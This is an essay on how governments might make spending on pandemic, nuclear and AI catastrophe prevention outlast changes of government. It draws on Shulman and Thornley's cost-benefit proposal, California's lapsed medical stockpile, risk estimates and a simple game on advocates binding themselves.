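# Binding commitments to stabilise government policy on catastrophic risk across changes of government

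## What the commitments are and why a new government can undo them

Governments sometimes try to settle in advance how much they will spend on guarding against pandemics, nuclear war, AI disasters and similar catastrophes, so that the spending outlasts a bad budget year or a change of government. A binding commitment consists of a rule and something that deters governments from abandoning it. The best-developed proposal is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They want governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test, plus whatever citizens would willingly pay for on behalf of future generations. They also want campaigners for these measures to promise to ask for no more.

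Scholars of climate policy have worked on the same problem for longer. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) reviews the research in more than twenty journals and still lists credible commitment among the field's persistent problems.

### A Californian stockpile

In May 2006, amid fears that the H5N1 strain of bird flu would start to spread between people, California's Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, proposed spending $400 million on emergency medical capacity. His targets matched levels recommended by two federal health agencies. The planned purchases included 7,183 ventilators (enough to double the number in the state), 3.7 million courses of antiviral medicine and two mobile field hospitals, according to the California Department of Finance's *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006). Officials'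 worst case was a flu that made a third of Californians ill and killed 35,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State purchases 3 mobile hospitals*. The plan needed a two-thirds vote, as the Los Angeles Times' *Flu Preparedness Would Make State a Leader* reported, and the Democratic legislature supported it, according to a commentary from the Hoover Institution.

Schwarzenegger's successor, the Democrat Jerry Brown, took office in 2011 and faced a deficit that the California Department of Finance's *May Revision 2011-12 Summary* (2011) put at $25.4 billion. His first budget eliminated the $1.7 million a year for storing and maintaining the three hospitals the state owned by then, according to the State of California's *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011). In the Center for Public Integrity's *Lance Williams details California's loss of COVID-19 medical supplies*, the reporter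 Lance Williams put the programme's start-up cost at more than $200 million and the saving from closing it at about $5.8 million a year, or roughly one dollar for every 4,400 dollars of the deficit. The state gave away some 2,400 ventilators. When covid arrived in 2020, California released 21 million N95 masks, some of them past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye*.

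The change of government only partly explains why California dropped the upkeep. Schwarzenegger left office because his term ended, not because he lost an election, and Democrats controlled the legislature both when it backed the plan and when it dropped the upkeep. *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'*, a 2011 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, says that legislators of both parties agreed to the cut. The governorship changed hands, the legislature changed its position, and a recession pushed both towards the cut. These causes call for different remedies, so it is important to have separate terms for them.

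### The terms

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of an event that kills a very large number of people. For a village of 10,000 people below an old dam, that event is the collapse of the dam. Writers set different thresholds for "very large". Shulman and Thornley reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion people, far more than the 35,000 deaths that worried California.

*Cost-benefit analysis* (CBA) compares a policy's costs with its benefits in money, valuing the benefits at what people would pay for them. Strengthening the dam passes the test if the work costs less than the villagers would pay for the extra safety. To value safety, analysts use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is the total that many people would pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. Suppose the work lowers each villager's chance of drowning by 1 in 10,000.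 Among 10,000 villagers, it saves one life on average, so if each would pay $1,000 for it, the VSL is $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life. Analysts estimate the VSL from everyday choices, such as what people spend on smoke alarms or the extra pay they want for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

The *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits, much as most people would prefer $100 today to $100 in ten years. If the strengthened dam begins protecting people in ten years, the $10 million benefit counts as $7.4 million at a rate of 3% and $5.1 million at 7%. If the benefit comes in a century, it counts as about $520,000 at 3% and less than $12,000 at 7%. Benefits to people who will live far in the future therefore count for almost nothing in an ordinary cost-benefit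 analysis.

They can still be counted through *altruistic willingness to pay* (AWTP), the amount citizens would pay purely for the sake of others, including future generations. As Shulman and Thornley note, the US Department of Justice set a precedent when it counted what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. In the village, each resident might give $20, for a total of $200,000, towards a store of seed and tools on high ground. The store would be useless to anyone now alive but would help whoever resettles the valley after a flood.

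A *longtermist* is someone particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. The village longtermist thinks mostly about who will live in the valley in five hundred years and, left to decide alone, might put half the village's income into the seed store. The *CBA-plus-AWTP rule* would allow far less. With a ten-year wait and a 3% rate, the council could spend up to $7.4 million on the dam and up to $200,000 on the store.

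### Two promises about one rule

The village longtermist can promise to ask the council only for what the rule allows, and the council can promise to follow the rule. These are separate promises, and each party can break its own. Shulman and Thornley recommend both within a page of each other, and the two are easy to confuse.

In the first promise, an advocate, a donor or a party assures everyone who might have to pay that its demands will not exceed a ceiling. Longtermists who make this promise may still argue in public that the far future matters, and if they persuade people, AWTP rises and the ceiling rises with it. But they give up lobbying for spending above the ceiling, in private as well as in public. They do so because a public that fears limitless demands may shut longtermists out altogether.

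The state makes the second promise, through executive orders, regulations or statutes. Under it, the government will neither overspend on catastrophes nor neglect them. Advocates cannot promise a minimum level of spending because they have no budget.

In California, a group called Californians Against Pandemics collected more than a million signatures for a ballot measure to tax incomes above $5 million and reserve the proceeds for pandemic prevention and response. If voters had passed it, the measure would have constrained the state to some degree without limiting what its backers asked for next. The campaign collapsed after a jury convicted one of its main funders, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The remaining backers withdrew the measure in return for a wider remit for an existing medical research programme. When KFF Health News asked whether that programme would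 get any more money, a state spokesperson could not say.

### Three ways for a commitment to fail

*Overreach* occurs when an advocate wins influence by sounding moderate, then breaks their promise by using that influence to ask for more than the rule allows. Shulman and Thornley take this worry seriously. They say that a government that gave overwhelming weight to the existence of future generations would have reason to raise taxes on consumption, cut Social Security and medical care, and build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation.

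*Time inconsistency* occurs when a plan that was best when made is no longer best for the same actor when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a village council votes after a leak in spring to inspect the dam every year. By autumn the leak seems less pressing, the school roof needs mending, and the same councillors skip the inspection, though they have learned nothing new about the dam. If new information had led them to skip it, that would be an honest change of plan, and in practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Under Governor Gavin Newsom, who was in office throughout the pandemic, California later cut the funding for its stockpile of protective equipment by a third. The state's finance department had concluded that it needed no more covid-related purchases, and the stockpile still held 26 million more masks than the 90-day supply in the state's own guideline, so the cut may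 have been an honest change of plan even though it looks like backsliding. A spending rule gives outsiders something to check such a cut against.

*Turnover* is the replacement of one government by another with different aims. The new council ran against the dam levy and won. A recent American case is clearer than the Californian one. In August 2025, under a new administration, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2025) announced that it was winding down its development of mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna had used against covid. The decision halted nearly $500 million worth of projects, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In May, the department had already cancelled a contract worth nearly $600 million for a bird flu vaccine, which the previous administration had signed. People who had never wanted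 the programme now ran it, so the reversal did not require anyone's resolve to weaken.

Some economists treat changes of government as a form of time inconsistency, since a state that reverses its policy looks inconsistent from outside whoever is in charge. In *Implementing Long-Term Climate Policy*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2009) treat time inconsistency and domestic politics as separate problems, and add a third, the lack of any authority above states. They argue that each problem is hard to solve on its own and that climate policy faces all three at once. For commitments within one country, the distinction between time inconsistency and domestic politics is worth keeping because the two problems have different remedies.

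The classic remedy for time inconsistency is self-binding. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. This works because he orders the ropes for himself and wants to be held by them. A government that doubts it will stick to its own policy can do something similar by paying up front or by attaching a penalty to backing out. An incoming government, however, did not choose to be bound. If the penalty for dropping a programme is embarrassment, it falls on the previous government, and the new one may even win votes by cutting the programme. Jon Elster, the political theorist who made the Ulysses comparison famous, at first treated constitutions as a people's way of binding itself, but later conceded that their makers often aim to bind others.

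California had bought the ventilators and hospitals up front and taken delivery, which is as firm as a spending commitment gets. But their upkeep still needed a few million dollars a year, and that money came up for decision in every budget. According to the 2011 opinion piece, the hospitals would be close to useless in a disaster without upkeep, because of the time needed to recalibrate the equipment and replace old medicines. The two-thirds vote of 2006 showed broad support at the start but did not protect the programme afterwards.

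The usual way to protect a policy from a change of government is *entrenchment*, which means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary decision, either by putting it in statute or by handing it to an independent body. But if advocates use a period of influence to write an excessive rule, entrenchment will protect that rule from the next government just as it would a good one. An advocate's pledge, by contrast, may calm the public but provides no money in next year's budget.

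### Why catastrophe policy is easy to cut

A new government can cancel any programme, but people who use roads or draw pensions notice when those are cut. The cost of a catastrophe programme is easy to find in this year's budget, while its benefit is that something does not happen. Four years of records on the mobile hospitals would have shown costs and no visible benefit. In 2012, when officials were deciding whether to keep the hospitals, California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reported that no catastrophe since 2006 had required their use.

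A government that dismantles its defences against catastrophe will usually look thrifty, because a catastrophe is unlikely to happen during its term. Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a pandemic as damaging as covid at about 1% a year, which gives a four-year term a 96% chance of passing without one. They put the risk of the far larger catastrophes that are their main subject at about 1.85% per decade, relying mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, so a four-year term has a more than 99% chance of passing without one of those. They expect the measures they recommend to lower that risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point over the decade, which by their arithmetic is well worth the money, but no voter could observe the reduction.

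When the consequences do come, they tend to fall on someone else. Covid came nine years after Brown's cut, when he had already left office. Expert warnings do little to change the incentive. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials long warned funding cuts would leave California vulnerable to pandemic* (2020) documented that California's health officials spent the decade before covid warning that cuts in federal money were weakening the state's defences, and that elected leaders made the cuts anyway. Individual citizens also have little reason to push back, because someone who campaigns for a safer world puts in a large share of the campaign's time and money but gets a tiny share of the safety.

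The political scientist Detlef Sprinz defines long-term policy problems as those that last at least a human generation, involve deep uncertainty and concern public goods, which benefit people whether or not they paid. The uncertainty lets a new government keep a rule on paper while weakening its effect. For example, one published estimate of the yearly risk of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 is 0.02% to 0.5%. A minister who switches from the top of that range to the bottom cuts the calculated benefit of prevention by a factor of 25.

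Some protections hold, at least while people remember the last crisis. Californian lawmakers rejected most of a $300 million cut to public health that Governor Newsom proposed. A 2020 state law requires hospitals to keep their own three-month supply of masks, gowns and other protective equipment. Because the hospitals pay for that supply, a governor would save the state little by ending the requirement.

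## What a cost-benefit and willingness-to-pay rule tells a government to spend

To decide what to buy under the CBA-plus-AWTP rule, a government needs a list of possible measures, their costs, and a judgement of how far they would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley supply all three for the United States. They value the benefits of a $400 billion package at $646 billion on cautious inputs and at about $8 trillion on the inputs they think more reasonable.

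### The calculation for the United States

Shulman and Thornley's package totals $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. About $300 billion of it goes on pandemics. For pandemic defences such as better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, they double the $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested over five years. They also include a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and sewage for signs of new pathogens and would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. Smaller sums go to the Biological Weapons Convention ($80 million a year), and to nuclear risk and AI safety and governance (up to $10 billion each over the decade).

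They judge, rather than measure, that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that share everything we know about our own and differ in everything we are unsure of, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

The rest is arithmetic. A global catastrophe in their sense kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's chance of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At a VSL of $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Finally,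 they assume that the government pays the whole cost on the first day and gets the whole benefit at the end of the tenth year, and they discount at 7% a year:

0.00055 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

On these inputs, the package would still break even if it cut the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. With a 0.5-point reduction, the Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life ($11.8 million) and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

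About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion on the cautious inputs. The margin is smaller using a measure from health economics, the value of a year of healthy life. If that value is $100,000, the benefit is $412 billion, just above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American analysts often cite for medical treatments, the benefit would be half that, well below the cost. Shulman and Thornley argue that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation and growth since the mid-1990s.

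The most robust check on the cost-benefit case leaves out unprecedented disasters and relies on how often pandemics as bad as covid have happened. One estimate puts the cost of covid to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a pandemic that bad from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, and the pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. The margin is thin, and the check assumes that the measures would prevent one such pandemic in five.

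### Britain and the last dollar

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, objected to a draft of their chapter that the cost-benefit argument would not work in Britain. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so the same fall in global risk saves about a fifth as many British lives. Ord also put the British government's VSL at about £2 million, roughly a fifth of the American figure, which makes the benefit to Britain about 25 times smaller. On the cautious inputs, Britain would get about $26 billion of benefit for $400 billion of spending. £2 million is nearer a third of the cautious $7 million, which would make the benefit about 14 times smaller instead, but the cost would still far exceed it. On the more generous inputs, the benefit falls from $8.05 trillion to about $320 billion, so Britain still could not justify buying the whole package alone.

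Thornley replied that countries could share the cost. A measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 points is too expensive for the United States alone on the cautious inputs, but it could be well worth the money for a coalition. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain, and that relying on them weakens the case for the rule. Thornley pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the United States found that acting alone was worthwhile, and that acting was even more worthwhile if others joined. When a measure isn't worthwhile for a country acting alone, a coalition is a fragile basis for a long-term commitment, because if one large partner leaves after an election, the measure may no longer pass the cost-benefit test for the remaining members.

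Ord's other objection also applies to the United States. Cost-benefit analysts ask whether each additional piece of spending is worth its cost, and a package can be worth its cost on average even if its less effective parts are not. If the package is only just worth its cost on average, as it is on the cautious inputs, a government that follows the rule should buy a smaller one.

The parts of the package may differ widely in how much risk they must remove to justify their budgets. On the cautious inputs, cutting risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, so the $10 billion for AI pays for itself if it removes about 0.15% of the AI risk that Ord's estimates imply for the decade. The $300 billion for pandemics would have to remove about 15% of the corresponding risk from engineered pandemics to break even, if the benefits of preventing smaller outbreaks are left out. The value of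 each measure also depends on what the government has already bought. In an example that Shulman and Thornley give for a different purpose, safer laboratory research would cut a 1% risk to 0.5% on its own, but only from 0.5% to 0.25% if the government had already halved the risk by building the observatory.

Thornley accepted that a fuller analysis should assess each measure separately. He argued that each would plausibly pass once more reasonable inputs replaced the cautious ones, and added a paragraph showing how favourable those inputs are. That is a fair answer to Ord, since the first calculation was meant to be pessimistic. But the estimated benefit per dollar spent rose from $1.60 to $20 with no change to the package and no new evidence about it. Ord had warned that analysts usually frown on letting speculative estimates decide a large spending choice. Thornley answered that an unbiased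 speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but a new minister could still choose a lower estimate.

### Newer estimates of the risk

The main risk estimates behind the calculation date from 2020 to 2022. Ord's 2020 figures for the next hundred years are a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley combine these into a 17% risk over the century and spread it evenly to get their 1.85% per decade. They support Ord's figures with a 2021 estimate of AI risk and a 2022 survey of AI researchers. They updated some figures in 2025 from the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070.

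The even spread now looks doubtful for AI. Ord's 10% combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive, with a median date of 2047 if it does. The experts' median date was 2050. If "artificial general intelligence" here means roughly what Ord meant by human-level AI, and his 20% still holds, the risk from AI rises to 16%, and half of it falls before about 2050. The risk per decade until then would be more than three times what an even spread of Ord's figure implies.

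The 20% figure is not settled, however. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Both figures are defensible, though the mean is about three times the median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on a near-identical question among the audience at a Harvard event, but those people had chosen to attend, so their answer is a poor guide for a government. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 12%.

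Estimates for biological risks also vary. In a list of possible precursors of existential catastrophe, three forecasters from the group Samotsvety (2024) put biological weapons at 2% to 2.5% and unintended biological or chemical disasters at 0.8% to 10%.

Officials also have to check which event an estimate describes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a June 2026 MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant any event with over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered the death of more than 10% of the world's population. Five billion deaths is 5,000 times the MIT study's threshold of a million, so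 an official who multiplied the study's probabilities by a 5/9 chance of death would greatly overstate the benefit.

### What economists would spend against AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models people who divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They shift money to safety until another dollar of consumption is worth as much to them as the extra chance of survival that dollar would buy. The main version assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even though this version places no value on future generations, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years.

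The figure is so large because the value of a statistical life is high compared with income. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to covid, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

The best level of spending depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 8.3% of GDP if the extinction risk is 0.5%, and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level is 5.9%. If the risk is 0.1%, or if spending is five times less effective, the best level is zero. Jones ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

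One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Shulman and Thornley's package includes about $1 billion a year for AI, although they assume a similar level of risk and a similar VSL. The figures differ because Shulman and Thornley test one list of measures, while Jones looks for the point at which spending should stop. Under the CBA-plus-AWTP rule, governments should fund every measure that passes, so a government following it would also have to find that point. If there are effective ways to spend the money, following the rule could require far more than $400 billion. An advocate's promise to stay within the rule would then reassure taxpayers less than Shulman and Thornley's package suggests.

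Growiec and Prettner (2025) also get large sums in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which models a planner who acts for humanity as a whole. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI takes over and kills everyone immediately, and a 1% chance that an AI which seemed safe does so after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove these risks. If AI would otherwise make the economy grow by 30% a year, the planner would give up about 18% of consumption with a discount rate of 5%, and about 96% with a rate of 0.2%.

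Their results depend even more on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, a planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for the growth if extra consumption loses value fairly slowly, but only a 0.28% chance if it loses value somewhat faster. Growiec and Prettner consider both settings reasonable enough to test, though they prefer the stricter one. Some official guidance on cost-benefit analysis, such as the British Treasury's Green Book, also uses this input to help set the discount rate.

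### Counting what citizens would pay for future generations

The sums so far leave out measures that would do little for anyone now alive. The main example is a refuge, a well-stocked shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save too few of today's citizens to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, so a government that follows the rule would fund one only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for it altruistically. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such measures, about 4% of the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's main package. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough for extensive refuges.

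The argument that governments should count such sums comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. People have moral commitments to nature, animals, foreigners and future generations, and they are worse off when someone compromises them. Posner and Sunstein argue that the best measure of this loss is what people would pay to prevent it, and that regulators should include it like any other loss. American regulators have sometimes done so, as when the Department of Justice justified a rule on prisons partly by counting what Americans would pay to prevent rape. In 1989 a court struck down the Department of the Interior's method of measuring environmental damage because it left out the value people place on knowing that wilderness exists. Posner and Sunstein suggest that courts might strike down other regulations for similar omissions. If they are right, a government could not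 simply drop altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP) from its analyses.

One objection is that people who care about others care about the costs others bear as well as the benefits they receive. If an analyst counts both, they cancel out, and if the analyst counts only the benefits, everyone pays for more than they want. Shulman and Thornley accept this in general but reply that future generations will not have to pay for the refuges. That is true if today's taxpayers pay, but later taxpayers will bear part of the cost if the government borrows the money.

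The state has a good reason to do this work, despite the objection that charities should do it instead. On an argument that draws on Posner and Sunstein, many people would contribute only if they knew that others were contributing too, and a government can guarantee that. But this reluctance to give alone also makes AWTP harder to measure. Analysts can infer the VSL from what people pay for smoke alarms, but they have to ask people directly about AWTP, because they cannot infer it from donations if people hold back until others give.

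People answer questions about what they would pay unreliably. In an American experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seemed to be expressing concern about birds in general rather than valuing the number saved. Someone who offers $5 for refuges may therefore also offer $5 for a single small refuge, and another $5 for each further cause an interviewer mentions.

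Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% when people were prompted to think about long-term consequences, and 77% when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Shulman and Thornley take this as a sign that longtermists could persuade the public. But a government that wanted a higher or lower figure for altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP) could get one by changing the questionnaire's introduction. The $5 figure is an illustration and does not come from a survey. At $1 per person the budget would be $330 million a year, and at $50 it would be $16.5 billion.

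### How far each input can move the answer

The table below changes one input of the cautious calculation at a time. The package costs $400 billion, so it fails the cost-benefit test wherever the benefit is below that. When the risk estimate changes, the package is still assumed to remove the same share of the total risk, about 5%, and each AI figure is treated as a risk over a century.

| Input | Setting | Benefit |
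|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | AI risk of 2.13% (superforecasters' median) | $360 billion |
| | AI risk of 5% (researchers' median) | $460 billion |
| | AI risk of 10% (Ord) | $646 billion |
| | AI risk of 16.2% (researchers' mean) | $890 billion |
| Effect size | 0.05 points | $320 billion |
| | 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion |
| VSL | $7 million | $646 billion |
| | $16.5 million | $1.5 trillion |
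| Discount rate | 7% | $646 billion |
| | 2% | $1.0 trillion |
| Whose lives count | Americans alive today | $517 billion |
| | Everyone in the world, at the American VSL | $18 trillion |

The discount rate matters least here, because the benefits arrive within ten years. Changing the value of a statistical life (VSL) can change the result by a factor of more than two. If a government uses one VSL for everything, lowering it to avoid spending on catastrophe prevention would also weaken the case for its road safety rules, which gives the figure some protection. But a government may use different values for different causes of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths from accidents, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same reasoning applies to deaths from nuclear winter and engineered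 pandemics.

The choice of whose lives to count has the largest effect in the table. This choice is ethical and political, and American governments have made it inconsistently. The Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide, while the Department of Transportation's figures are for American lives.

The effect size is the hardest input to check, and the published figures are far apart. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who makes an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. The smaller drop is 110 times the 0.1 percentage points in the cautious calculation. Gan presents the figures as results of a scenario built from judgements about risk. A government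 could not reasonably treat them as measurements, but an advocate for a larger budget could cite them.

Small changes in the inputs can also add up. A minister who wanted to cancel the package could use the superforecasters' figure for AI and count only Americans alive today, which would reduce the benefit to about $290 billion, and the rule would no longer support the spending. A supporter could choose an effect of 0.5 points, a VSL of $16.5 million and a discount rate of 2%, and get a benefit of more than $12 trillion. Both could claim to be following the rule and cite a published source for every number.

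The rule therefore binds a government only as far as its inputs are fixed. Official guidance already covers the value of a statistical life and the discount rate, although US administrations have changed the discount rates they use. No comparable guidance covers the risk of catastrophe or the effect of preventive measures. Dutch engineers could base their formula for dike heights on records of past water levels, but there is no record of past global catastrophes. Legislators could instead decide in advance which panel of forecasters to ask, what size of catastrophe to ask about, whether to use the median or the mean, and how often to repeat the exercise. If they leave these choices open, a new government can cancel the spending by choosing differently, without repealing the rule.

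## Why advocates for the long term would bind themselves to the rule

The CBA-plus-AWTP rule limits spending as well as requiring it, and longtermists are the most likely to want to exceed the limit. Anyone who thinks extinction would deprive an enormous number of future people of good lives can find a reason for almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should still accept the limit, both because they morally ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences and because they would achieve more by accepting it.

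### The bargain

Few people gain enough from a safer world to campaign for one, but longtermists will campaign anyway, because they care about future generations as well as living people. If they push for measures that pass a cost-benefit test, living people get protection worth paying for without having to organise for it. The same measures also make humanity more likely to have a future.

Living people may still fear that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power", as Shulman and Thornley put it, might use the government to impose burdens on the present for the sake of the future. The public may then keep longtermists out of policy altogether, and so lose campaigners who would have worked for its safety. A promise to stay within the rule removes the reason for this fear, because the rule is based on what citizens themselves would pay. The promise also saves the money that rival groups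 would otherwise spend on lobbying against each other.

The weakest part of this argument is its reliance on public fear of longtermism. Shulman and Thornley say only that people may worry and that this worry may push longtermists to the margins, and they cite no evidence of how many people are worried. If most voters have never heard of longtermism, or would not mind it, the promise gains longtermists very little.

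Shulman and Thornley argue that a longtermist who accepts the bargain would break it by keeping to the rule in public while privately asking officials for more, or by lobbying for extra once the government has funded everything the rule justifies. They also warn against a subtler breach, in which an advocate counts future generations when calculating a measure's cost per life saved, then compares the result with the thresholds that governments use for ordinary programmes. If governments funded everything that passed on those terms, they would spend more than most citizens would accept.

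### A game of admission

A simple game with invented payoffs shows why the promise could help both sides. The public moves first and either excludes the advocate from influence or admits them. If admitted, the advocate either keeps to the rule or overreaches.

| Outcome | Public | Advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Public excludes the advocate | 0 | 0 |
| Public admits, advocate keeps to the rule | 3 | 3 |
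| Public admits, advocate overreaches | −2 | 5 |

The game can be solved by working backwards from the last move. Once inside, the advocate gets 5 from overreaching and 3 from keeping to the rule, so the advocate overreaches. The public expects this and excludes the advocate, since it gets 0 from exclusion and −2 from overreach. Both end up with 0, although both would have had 3 if the public had admitted the advocate and the advocate had kept to the rule. If the advocate can give up the option of overreaching beforehand, or attach a penalty of more than 2 to it, keeping to the rule becomes the better choice and the public can safely admit them.

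The public does not need to be certain that the advocate will keep to the rule. If it puts the probability at *q*, admission is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) to it, which is positive when *q* is above 40%. The promise has to be more convincing when people think longtermists could do more harm. If the public would lose 12 from overreach instead of 2, for example, *q* has to be above 80%.

The game also shows why the promise must still hold after the government has funded every justified measure. Suppose the same payoffs recur in each term of government and the public cannot take influence back. If an advocate keeps to the rule for one term and overreaches for the next two, the public ends up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so a public that looks ahead will exclude the advocate at the start. An exception for private lobbying would do similar damage, because a private request can raise spending as much as a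 public one.

If voters could remove the advocate after one term of overreach, they would get 3 − 2 = 1, and admitting the advocate would be worth the risk even without a promise. The argument for self-binding is therefore strongest for people whose influence voters cannot easily withdraw, such as advisers, officials and donors, and weaker for elected politicians, whom voters can already remove.

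### The hitchhiker and the moral trader

Shulman and Thornley compare the longtermist's position to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward to take him home, but he can pay only when they arrive. He never does anything he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice gives him away. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows he would not pay. The other driver can tell, so she refuses to take him, and he spends the night in the desert.

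He cannot solve the problem by resolving to pay. As Parfit points out, nobody can decide to do something they know they will not do. He would have to become someone who keeps promises even at his own expense. Parfit argues that self-interest gives him a reason to make this change if he can, because trustworthy people get lifts.

Longtermists gain political influence in exchange for restraint afterwards. If people shut out longtermists they cannot trust, concern for the long-term future gives longtermists a reason to become people who would keep to the rule even when breaking it would help the future.

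A longtermist's promise is harder to believe than the stranded man's. The man's face reveals his intentions, but a lobbyist's intentions are harder to read, so the public needs other evidence that an advocate is sincere. The man is also tempted only by self-interest, whereas a longtermist might regard breaking the promise as a duty. Ord (2015) discusses this problem in *Moral Trade* for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. If nobody can enforce a deal and no reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong for them to carry out their side. People who think that breaking a promise is wrong in itself are easier to trust. The best-known argument for longtermism appeals to the results of our choices, so people who know the argument have some reason to be cautious about longtermists' promises.

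Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In his main example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better for the deal. In another example, two colleagues plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. Because these donations would have cancelled out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. Shulman and Thornley hope that longtermists and their opponents can make the same kind of saving if they stop lobbying against each other.

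Ord thinks lack of trust is the main obstacle to such deals. Victoria has to trust that Paul is not eating meat, and that he would not have given it up anyway. The second kind of trust seems less important in the longtermists' bargain, because the public gains from admitting an advocate who keeps to the rule, whether or not that advocate was ever tempted to break it. But Ord also notes that people may take up a harmful practice in the hope of being paid to stop. An advocate could similarly start with outrageous demands to win credit for dropping them.

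### What the promise costs longtermists

Longtermists give up little by promising to follow the rule if it already gives them most of what they want. Shulman and Thornley compare the rule with a "strong longtermist policy", which assumes that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction or a collapse from which it never recovers.

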